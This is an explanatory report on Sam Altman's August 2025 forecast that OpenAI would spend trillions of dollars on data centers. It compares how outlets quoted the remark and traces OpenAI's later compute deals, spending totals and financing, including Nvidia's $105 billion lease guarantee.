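# Sam Altman's August 2025 statement that OpenAI would spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers

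## What Altman said at the dinner and how it was reported

On Thursday 14 August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dinner with a small group of reporters in San Francisco. He told them to expect that "in the not very distant future" the company would "spend trillions of dollars on data center construction". He predicted that economists would call this crazy and reckless. OpenAI was then a private company with revenue running at about $13 billion a year, according to a JPMorgan analyst quoted in *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025). "Trillions" means at least two trillion, which is roughly 150 years of revenue at that rate.

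News outlets repeated the remark within days, often in words Altman had not used, so any check on the forecast has to start from his original wording.

### Data centers, and why an AI company wants so many

An AI data center is a very large building, or a campus of them, full of specialised chips that work together, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). On KQED's radio programme *AI Reshapes the Economy and Roils Geopolitics, Even as GPT-5 Fizzles* that month, Mat Honan, the editor of MIT Technology Review, described "a lot of chips wired together in giant buildings", which use huge amounts of electricity and need water for cooling.

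People in the industry call processing power "compute", and an AI company uses it for training and inference. Training builds a model by having chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference continues for as long as people use the product, and its cost grows with the number of users and the amount of computation per answer.

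The usual measure of a data center's size is the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Roytburg (2025) notes that demand in San Diego went just past five gigawatts during a record heat wave. A one-gigawatt data center running at full capacity needs about a fifth of that.

Altman justified the spending by pointing to customer demand. "Most of what we're building out at this point is the inference," he said at the dinner, according to Axios' *Sam Altman*. He expected billions of people a day to be talking to ChatGPT before long. As an example, he said that OpenAI could spend $300 billion on data centers and sell $400 billion of services, and that without the data centers "we just keep disappointing our customers". He also said that OpenAI had better models than the ones on sale but lacked the capacity to offer them, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed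 up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). A month later, at a building site in Texas, he told reporters that everything OpenAI was then building would still fall short of the demand for ChatGPT alone, according to Fortune's *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025).

Competition is another motive for the build-out, which Honan called an arms race to own the infrastructure that a product with a billion users would need.

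All of this evidence of shortage comes from Altman, who needed investors to believe in it. He predicts billions of daily users "if you project our growth forward", but growth can slow. On the same KQED programme, Zoë Schiffer of Wired asked whether more computing power still produced better models, and the host, Alexis Madrigal, pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese model that did well on comparatively little hardware. Schiffer's doubt applies mostly to training. The case for spending on inference depends on how many people use the product and how heavily. A more efficient model would reduce that spending too, unless people responded to the lower price by using it more.

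### The dinner

OpenAI held the dinner as damage control. A week earlier, it had released GPT-5, its new family of models, and immediately cut users off from GPT-4o and other older models. This caused the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, written by one of the guests. Altman, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and head of ChatGPT Nick Turley met ten reporters at Dalida, a Mediterranean restaurant. Everything was on the record except what the executives said over dessert.

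Axios reported that Altman took questions for an hour and a half. Many were about GPT-5. He admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch, but said that traffic from outside developers' software had doubled in 48 hours and that "We're out of GPUs", according to The Verge's interview, excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He mentioned the trillions in the same conversation, speaking informally in a week when OpenAI was short of chips, and was not presenting a budget.

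The restaurant was loud. Platformer's reporter used a phone to capture the conversation, but it missed parts, so the reporter relied on handwritten notes. Neither OpenAI nor any of the guests appears to have published a recording or full transcript, so the record of Altman's exact wording depends on each newsroom's account.

### The wording

At least three newsrooms, Bloomberg, Axios and The Verge, printed the remark from their own reporting. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, ran Bloomberg's story as *OpenAI's Sam Altman Expects to Spend 'Trillions' on Infrastructure* (2025). The Fortune article *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) quotes The Verge's version at length. In all three versions, Altman said to expect OpenAI to "spend trillions of dollars", but the part of the remark about economists differs slightly.

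| | Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal | Axios | The Verge, in Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What economists will do | "wring their hands and say" | "wring their hands and be like" | "wringing their hands, saying" |
| What they will say | "This is so crazy, it's so reckless, and whatever" | "Oh, this is so crazy. It's so reckless," and whatever | "This is so crazy, it's so reckless" |
| How OpenAI will answer | "Let us do our thing" | "Let us, like, do our thing" | "Let us do our thing" |

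The outlets appear to have tidied Altman's words to different degrees. Axios kept the most verbal clutter, so its version is probably closest to what he said. Bloomberg put the words "data center construction" outside its quotation marks, but Axios and The Verge both quote the phrase, so he probably used it.

The many later stories add little to this, and most took the quotation from one reporter's notes. Fortune's two August articles and Gizmodo's *As People Ridicule GPT-5, Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Need 'Trillions'* credit The Verge. CNBC also credited The Verge for the remarks about a bubble, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Sam Altman sees AI bubble forming as industry spending surges* excerpts.

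### What the sentence commits him to

Altman phrased the remark as a forecast ("You should expect") and did not claim that OpenAI had approved a budget or signed a contract, so it carries less weight than a promise. But he runs the company, and "let us do our thing" leaves little doubt that he meant to make the forecast come true, which gives the remark more weight than an analyst's guess.

"Trillions" means at least $2 trillion, with no upper limit. The obvious comparison at the time was Stargate, a venture Altman had announced at the White House in January 2025 with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. Stargate was to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure over four years. Insurance Journal reported that Altman envisioned spending far more than that, and even $2 trillion would be four times as much.

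By August, most of Stargate was still a plan. OpenAI had announced in July that Oracle would develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for the project, on top of a first site in Abilene, Texas. The Wall Street Journal reported that same week that the new Stargate company had not yet completed a deal for any data center.

Madrigal, the KQED host, put the year's likely capital spending at $70 billion for Meta, $85 billion for Google, $100 billion for Microsoft and $105 billion for Amazon, a total of $360 billion. At that rate, the four companies together would take about five and a half years to spend $2 trillion.

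Strictly, "data center construction" covers land, buildings, power and cooling, but most people in the industry would also include the chips, which account for much of the cost. Altman also left open whether OpenAI would build and own the data centers or rent them from companies that did. Any later tally of the spending depends heavily on whether rent counts as construction.

Altman's phrase "the not very distant future" doesn't specify a year. Bloomberg's summary loosened it to "over time", while Brady (2025), in another Fortune newsletter, changed it to "the coming years". Three years would be a fair reading, and ten would be a stretch but possible. Without a date, nobody can show that Altman missed a deadline, so the forecast carries less risk for him but is also less useful to others.

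He gave no source for the money either, beyond saying that OpenAI might design a new kind of financial instrument.

Altman himself used the words "crazy" and "reckless", attributing them to imagined economists and quoting no real one. Semafor's *OpenAI's Sam Altman points to AI 'bubble'* (2025) shortened this to a statement that OpenAI would spend the money "even if economists think it 'reckless'", which a hurried reader could take to mean that economists had already called the spending reckless. Some economists were worried about AI that summer. Nolan cites one, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, but Slok was writing a month before the dinner, about share prices, and could not have been answering Altman.

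Altman may have had other critics in mind. In a later podcast interview, he recalled OpenAI's first approaches to cloud companies, chip makers and energy suppliers about buying on this scale. Nearly all of them had told him that he was completely mad and that no industry worked that way, even though they stood to profit from the orders, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese-language account of the interview.

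### The paraphrases

The closest paraphrase is "expects", the verb in Insurance Journal's headline. The article's first line describes him as "wanting" to spend trillions. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says human-made content will "go up in value dramatically"* uses "plans to", and Axios wrote of "plans to spend literally trillions of dollars" on creating a whole range of products and services. "Wanting" is a reasonable inference from his tone. "Plans" is a stretch because it suggests a schedule with figures, and Altman mentioned none. The Axios line also describes the spending as going to products rather than data centers, although the full quotation a few lines later corrects this.

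eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble* turned the forecast into a flat statement of fact in its headline. This is a smaller fault than it looks. When a chief executive says that you should expect his company to do something, "will" is roughly what he wants you to hear. It does drop the one word that marks the sentence as a prediction.

"Need" is a worse paraphrase, because in none of the three versions does Altman say that ChatGPT's growth requires trillions. Gizmodo used the word in its headline, and the summary at the top of Roytburg's article has Altman predicting that OpenAI "will need to spend trillions on data centers to scale ChatGPT". He did complain of shortages that evening and say that ChatGPT would grow enormously. The difference matters to anyone judging the plan, because an outsider could test a claimed need against the number of users and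 the cost of serving each of them, and Altman gave no such calculation. Gizmodo also wrote that OpenAI was "about to spend the GDP of France", which is a little over $3 trillion. The writer added both the timing and the comparison with France.

The reports that Altman wanted to raise trillions depart furthest from his words. The Verge's reporter, who was at the dinner, wrote that Altman "wants to raise trillions of dollars to build data centers", according to an excerpt published by OODA Loop. A Fortune newsletter headline used the phrase "raising trillions", which suggests that the fundraising had already begun. Altman spoke of spending trillions, and a company can do that without raising the whole sum itself, for example by using its earnings or renting buildings that another company borrowed money to build. He said that OpenAI might design a new kind of financial instrument to fund the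 spending and was "working on it".

The word "raising" may also lead readers to confuse the August remark with an older story. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand global chip-making capacity. One person familiar with the talks told the paper that the project could require as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Investors, chip makers and power companies would pay for new chip factories, existing manufacturers would run them, and OpenAI would be a large customer. Altman joked online about asking for $8 trillion. In March, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, and he called the figure misinformation.

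That number therefore cannot supply what the 2025 remark left out. It was an anonymous estimate for chip factories funded by outside investors, and Altman disowned it. At Dalida, he used "trillions" himself, on the record, to describe spending on data centers, and said OpenAI would spend the money.

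## What "spend trillions" means: deals, commitments and spending plans

Since the dinner, reported figures for OpenAI's data center spending have ranged from $46 million a quarter to $1.4 trillion. Both can be right, because people use "spending" to mean at least five different things.

An ambition is the loosest kind of figure, a sum that an executive says the company will eventually spend but that no contract requires. A commitment is a promise to buy or lease future capacity from a particular supplier, and it may be binding, conditional or only an upper limit. The compute spending plan that OpenAI gives its investors is the total it expects to pay for computing power up to a stated year. Construction cost includes chips, and partners pay most of it at most of OpenAI's sites. Cash paid is money that has already left OpenAI's accounts.

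The Ohio campus shows how much a deal's construction cost, OpenAI's commitment and its spending plan can differ. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts at a former uranium plant in Pike County. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available". The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, so OpenAI should pay no rent on the site before then. SB Energy also plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SB Energy bears that $37.2 billion construction cost. The lease commits OpenAI to 20 years of rent, but a spending plan that runs to the end of 2030 should include only the rent due by then.

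Adding the rent to the construction cost would count the same building twice, because SB Energy recovers that cost through the rent.

Altman said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on "data center construction," but its partners do most of the building. OpenAI's own capital spending was $46 million in the first three months of 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, it would need almost 11,000 years to spend $2 trillion. Altman was therefore presumably counting either what partners build for OpenAI or what OpenAI pays to use it. The payments fit his statement better, because he said OpenAI would spend the money. They are also easier to check, because the company gives investors a total for them.

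OpenAI may be moving back towards owning its sites. In July, 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that the company had revived an internal plan to take more control of its data centers and had committed $20 billion to a new one in Georgia. Collins's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (2026) puts the same 3.2-gigawatt project at $30 billion, which is still a small fraction of a trillion.

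### The deals

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced or confirmed large agreements with six suppliers. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, AMD is its main rival, and Broadcom helps other companies design their own chips. The Ohio lease followed in August 2026.

| Partner and date | Capacity | Face value | How binding | By late 2026 |
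|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2025 | 4.5 GW, later 6 GW in total | About $300 billion over five years | Contract | Most of the 6 GW still in development |
| Nvidia, 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW | Up to $100 billion, from Nvidia to OpenAI | Letter of intent | Replaced by a $30 billion share purchase |
| AMD, 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | Undisclosed | Agreement in stages | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
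| Broadcom, 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | Undisclosed | Term sheet (an outline of terms) | 1.3 GW planned for Broadcom's fiscal 2027 |
| Microsoft, 28 October 2025 | Undisclosed | $250 billion | Contract | No public timetable |
| Amazon, 3 November 2025 | 2 GW of Amazon's own chips, added in 2026 | $38 billion, later $138 billion over eight years | Contract | Enlarged in February 2026 |
| SB Energy (Ohio), 17 August 2026 | About 8 GW | Undisclosed | Lease, dependent on permits and financing | First 800 MW due in 2028 |

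The later figures for Oracle, Broadcom, Microsoft and Amazon come from a Chinese-language article of September 2026 by 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

The Nvidia deal is the easiest to misread, because the $100 billion was money for Nvidia to invest in OpenAI, not money for OpenAI to spend. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems was deployed. Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). By February, they had replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, as eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reports.

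OpenAI still went on ordering the chips. In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, more than the amount in the letter of intent. Nvidia has an option to extend its support for the Ohio site beyond the initial 4.25 gigawatts to the remaining 3.75, which could raise the total to about 16 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026).

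The capacities in the table overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply chips, while Oracle and SB Energy supply places to run them. The Ohio campus will hold only Nvidia equipment, so its 8 gigawatts are already counted in Nvidia's 16.

OpenAI's cloud contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon total $688 billion. Dina, relaying financial statements that The Information had reviewed, puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at about $665 billion on 31 March 2026, most of it for compute. The closeness of the two totals suggests that the cloud contracts make up nearly all of what OpenAI had firmly promised to buy by then, and that the chip deals with AMD and Broadcom contributed little, but this is an inference because Dina gives no breakdown by supplier.

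Oracle's accounts offer a partial check from the seller's side. Its backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn from all customers, reached $638 billion, up 363% in a year, according to 鲍 and 张. That is easily large enough to include OpenAI's $300 billion commitment, but Oracle still has to build most of the data centers before it can bill OpenAI for them.

### The totals, from $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

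In the autumn of 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the figure rose to $750 billion in July. The highest 2026 total, $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. The Financial Times reported it in September, and Stan (2026) compares it with the $600 billion target in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

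| Date of the figure | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | To 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation for a computing deal | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The averages for the two middle rows assume that the count starts in 2026.

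In February, OpenAI cut its average planned spending per year by 31%, from $175 billion to $120 billion. The total fell by 57%, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* compares only the totals, listing $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $750 billion as successive projections "through 2030", although the $1.4 trillion covered about three more years than the others.

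Even that may overstate it, because a company that is building up capacity spends less in the early years than in the later ones, and Altman gave no yearly schedule for his $1.4 trillion. If spending began at about $39 billion in the first year and rose by that amount each year, it would total $1.4 trillion over eight years and $583 billion over the first five. On that assumption, the February target matches the first five years of the old plan.

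The categories may have changed as well. Altman was talking about commitments, which can include options and letters of intent, while the February figure was a target for what OpenAI would pay. Stan similarly warns that part of the latest increase, of 43%, may be a matter of definition, because the February figure covered "compute" and the July presentation covered computing power and infrastructure. The timing gives some support to this, since the $106 billion gap between the $750 billion and $856 billion totals is easier to explain if they measure different things. Both date from July, and The New York Times' DealBook was still reporting $750 billion in September, according to 鲍 and 张.

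The 2026 figures still seem to show an increase. Hess's two numbers are both for compute spending by 2030, and the later one is 25% higher. On the broadest definition, though, OpenAI's planned spending per year was almost exactly the same in July as in the autumn of 2025.

All of these totals far exceed the company's revenue. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, above its target of $10 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It expects about $36 billion in 2026. The $856 billion is 66 times the 2025 revenue and 24 times the revenue expected for 2026, and an average year of the plan would cost almost five times the 2026 figure. The plan assumes that revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the 2026 level. Shilov (2026) writes in the headline of *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* that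 the compute bill "outpaces tenfold revenue surge".

### What a gigawatt costs

The cost per gigawatt can be estimated from the Ohio project. Nvidia expects revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of its systems on the first 4.25 gigawatts, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The power plant and transmission lines add just under $5 billion per gigawatt if they serve all 8 gigawatts. SB Energy has not disclosed what the buildings will cost, but the Georgia project gives a rough idea. Its $20 billion to $30 billion for 3.2 gigawatts is $6 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt, which is far too little to include the chips.

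That makes a total of $46 billion to $61 billion per gigawatt. The two sites measure gigawatts differently. OpenAI's 8 gigawatts in Ohio count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, which is why Deutscher can call the same place a 10-gigawatt campus, while Georgia's 3.2 gigawatts are the electricity supply for the whole site. This difference changes the estimate only slightly because chips make up most of the cost. Altman tied the $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, which also falls within the range, so $50 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable round estimate.

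At that price, $2 trillion would pay for 40 gigawatts. The 16 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, 10 of Broadcom's, 6 of AMD's and 2 of Amazon's total 34 gigawatts, or about $1.7 trillion. Each figure covers a different make of chip, so the total avoids the double counting in the table's capacity column.

This is the strongest argument for Altman's remark. If all these deals go ahead in full, the data centers built for OpenAI will cost close to $2 trillion, whoever pays for them. That is far from certain, because Broadcom had signed only a term sheet and the sixteenth gigawatt of Nvidia equipment depends on an option. The total would also be lower if chips from Broadcom and Amazon turn out to be cheaper than Nvidia's, as they may.

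Replacing chips could raise the total further. Nvidia expects the Ohio site to go through "multiple upgrade cycles" over 20 years. Equipping all 8 gigawatts with chips once would cost $280 billion to $380 billion at Nvidia's prices. Three rounds would cost about $1 trillion on this one campus, but the last would fall in the 2040s, later than most people would understand by Altman's "not very distant future".

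### What is running, and what OpenAI has paid

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, including everything it rented. That is less than 6% of the 34 gigawatts in the deals. More capacity has opened since, but most of the big sites are still under construction.

*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a data center under construction in New Mexico with chips that Oracle will own and OpenAI will use. Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many companies used in 2023. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus in Texas for OpenAI called Stargate Frontier. Work was well under way in October, and on 19 November the state permitted a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant to power the campus, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears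 the Way*. An earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs. The data centers in Georgia and Ohio should get their first electricity in 2028.

Widespread supply shortages limit OpenAI's spending, because it cannot spend money on capacity that has not been built. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand, and that Broadcom warned that the availability of land, power and buildings would determine when its chips for OpenAI could start operating.

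OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025. Nearly $6 billion of that went on sales and marketing, and the rest covered salaries as well as compute, so compute must have cost less than about $28 billion. There is no public total for 2026. Even if OpenAI spent $72 billion on compute this year, twice its expected revenue, it would have paid less than $100 billion for compute since the dinner, which is less than a twentieth of $2 trillion.

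Better figures will not be available until OpenAI lists on the stock market. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed its papers confidentially, so the public cannot read them. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, outsiders are relying mostly on leaks to newspapers, which is one reason the totals are hard to reconcile.

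### When the total could reach a trillion

No current plan reaches $1 trillion by 2030. The largest, at $856 billion, is $144 billion short.

OpenAI's latest announcement does not close that gap. On 5 November 2026 the company published data center "commitments" in which it promised the communities where it builds that it would pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades, use less power when the grid is under strain, and stop asking local officials for non-disclosure agreements. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, mentions no new capacity or spending for computing.

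The timing had to do with politics. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, and voters had approved dozens of local measures against AI projects. The day after the vote, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The executives announced no cuts or delays. In Texas, where OpenAI has two of its largest sites, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on pausing all data center permits, Thomas notes.

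If OpenAI carries out its $856 billion plan and keeps paying the plan's average of $171 billion a year after 2030, its total payments since the start of 2026 will pass $1 trillion in 2031 and $2 trillion in 2037. Flat spending is a pessimistic assumption, because OpenAI expects its revenue to grow tenfold. If payments instead rise by the same amount each year, from about $57 billion in 2026 to $285 billion in 2030, and continue rising at that pace, the total will pass $2 trillion late in 2033, about eight years after Altman's statement.

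## How OpenAI could pay for it: partners' debt, supplier guarantees and the "new kind of financial instrument"

According to Insurance Journal, Altman said at the dinner that he suspected OpenAI could design "a very interesting new kind of financial instrument for finance and compute", one that nobody had yet worked out. He didn't describe it. He also expected the company to go public someday and eventually make "huge profits", but neither would pay for data centers in the next few years.

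OpenAI wanted an unusual form of financing because it loses money. A lender earns only interest if a borrower does well but can lose the whole loan if it fails, so it looks for steady profits or property it can seize. Rating agencies grade borrowers on this basis, and those with the better grades, called investment grade, pay the lowest interest rates. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. It could still borrow in its own name, but each extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year.

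Estimates of how much money OpenAI needs have risen quickly. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) wrote that the company depended on near-constant fundraising, and cited a forecast, made before its latest computing deals, that it would burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029. Two weeks later HSBC estimated that OpenAI would still be $207 billion short by 2030 and would have to fill the gap with debt, new shares or faster revenue growth, according to Fortune (2025). By early 2026 OpenAI itself expected to burn $25 billion that year and $57 billion in 2027, The Decoder reported. It had ended 2025 with about $40 billion in cash, less than half of what it expected to burn in those two years.

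### Shares, partners' debt and long leases

Selling shares is the simplest way to raise money, because OpenAI never has to pay it back. According to The Decoder, the company was negotiating early in 2026 to sell more than $100 billion of shares at a valuation of around $750 billion, with SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly taking part. Altman said in November that the past year had brought "way too much investor demand and not enough supply".

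Even so, raising $100 billion at that valuation means giving up about an eighth of the company. OpenAI couldn't raise $2 trillion this way, because the whole company is worth less than half that.

Partners therefore have to raise most of the construction money. For the Ohio campus, SB Energy will start with equity, which may come from SoftBank and from SB Energy's own stock market listing. It will then probably add project finance loans and perhaps bonds, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The borrower repays a project finance loan from a single project's income, in this case OpenAI's rent, and the project serves as security.

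OpenAI's credit is still a problem, because anyone lending to SB Energy has to consider whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in year 15. If lenders doubt it, they will charge SB Energy a higher interest rate, which SB Energy will pass on in the rent.

Suppliers also invest in their customer. Besides buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already owns shares. By 26 July, Nvidia had $99 billion in equity investments in its partners and had promised another $25 billion, according to its quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In August it signed preliminary agreements with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. SEC staff had made this easier in July by exempting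 some data center debt from a rule that requires those who package loans for sale to keep part of the risk, as Hong (2026) explains in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

### The dispute over a government backstop

A government guarantee would solve the credit problem most completely. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against each dollar of its own money.

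Friar corrected herself within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that industry and government each had a part to play in building American capacity.

Altman replied at length on X the next day, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He argued that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on the work. His one exception was loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which OpenAI had discussed with the government and which he treated as a separate matter of industrial policy.

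Friar correctly described what a guarantee does, and nine months later OpenAI got one from Nvidia. Governments are also helping with the Ohio project, part of which stands on federal land. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, SB Energy is to build the $33 billion gas plant, Japan is financing it under a trade deal, and the US government owns it. None of this contradicts Altman's post, because none of it is a federal guarantee of OpenAI's data center, but public money is paying one of the site's largest costs.

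### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia has promised SB Energy up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults on its lease of the Ohio campus. In exchange, the campus's first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

The arrangement is a residual value guarantee, in which a third party promises to cover the shortfall, up to a cap, if a leased asset turns out to be worth less than a set amount. The Next Web compares it to a car lease.

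In July, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole 8-gigawatt campus. About four-fifths of the reduction from that figure came from covering only 4.25 gigawatts, which would have come to about $133 billion at the July price per gigawatt. If Nvidia uses its option to cover the rest on the same terms as the first 4.25 gigawatts, its total exposure will be close to $200 billion.

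The guarantee can take effect if OpenAI fails to pay, or if it becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price or, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers, up to the cap. OpenAI then owes Nvidia everything it has paid, according to the filing of 17 August quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Nvidia can also take over the lease, or put off the decision for up to a year while it covers the project's costs.

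As a hypothetical example, suppose Nvidia guarantees that the lease on one building is worth at least $10 billion but caps its payment at $5 billion, and OpenAI then stops paying.

| What SB Energy manages to do | Recovers | Shortfall | Nvidia pays | SB Energy and its lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a tenant at the same rent | $10 billion | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Finds a tenant at a lower rent | $6 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
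| Finds no tenant and sells | $3 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

In the last case OpenAI owes Nvidia $5 billion. If OpenAI is bankrupt and its creditors get ten cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $500 million. State of AI emphasizes this risk, since OpenAI's promise to repay falls due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent. The promise is worth more if the default comes from a temporary shortage of cash, because OpenAI would then survive to repay.

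The August filing left out the actual guaranteed values, which matter more than the cap for estimating Nvidia's likely loss. The contract that Nvidia later published bases them on data center, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

News reports disagree about some of the terms. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives the lease as 10 years, but the announcement by Nvidia (2026) and its quarterly filing both give 20. According to The Next Web's headline, Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent. In the filing, Nvidia describes its guarantees as "limited to defined portions of lease and power payments", so they cover some of the rent. On its blog, Nvidia adds "a specified residual-value commitment". The filing and the blog post are compatible, because Nvidia guarantees the value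 of a lease, which is mostly future rent. The Next Web is right that Nvidia won't simply pay each month's bill when OpenAI misses it.

Nvidia's guarantee lets OpenAI rely on Nvidia's credit and could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion, though Nvidia may never pay any of it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) wrongly presents that limit as planned spending, describing Nvidia as agreeing "to spend as much as $105 billion". As of December 2026, Nvidia couldn't owe anything under the guarantee, which takes effect in nine phases as buildings open and leases begin, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, most of which falls in 2028. The amount shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating of its own.

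The guarantee covers only land, power and buildings, so the chips for the first phase, which cost $150 billion to $200 billion a generation, need separate financing. In July, Nvidia was also considering a deal to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The August agreements with investment firms could help finance those purchases, but Nvidia's filing does not link the agreements to OpenAI.

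This guarantee could be the instrument Altman had in mind, but neither Nvidia's announcement, which quotes him, nor its quarterly filing makes the connection, and neither do Rooprai and Bautzer or The Next Web. The link is therefore only a comparison. The guarantee does what he wanted, since it lets someone build for OpenAI on better terms than OpenAI's own credit would allow. But Altman had promised something the world had not yet figured out, and residual value guarantees are an old device, so only the size of this one and the choice of guarantor are new.

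### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the customer that buys its products. Critics object that this can disguise weak demand. If OpenAI needs Nvidia's support to buy Nvidia's chips, investors can learn less from Nvidia's sales about what customers would pay on their own.

It also concentrates risk. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and the value of its OpenAI shares, and would owe money on the guarantee, all at once. SB Energy would need a new tenant when demand for AI data centers was probably weak. State of AI adds that nobody has had to re-let an AI campus of several gigawatts, so there is no past price to use as a guide.

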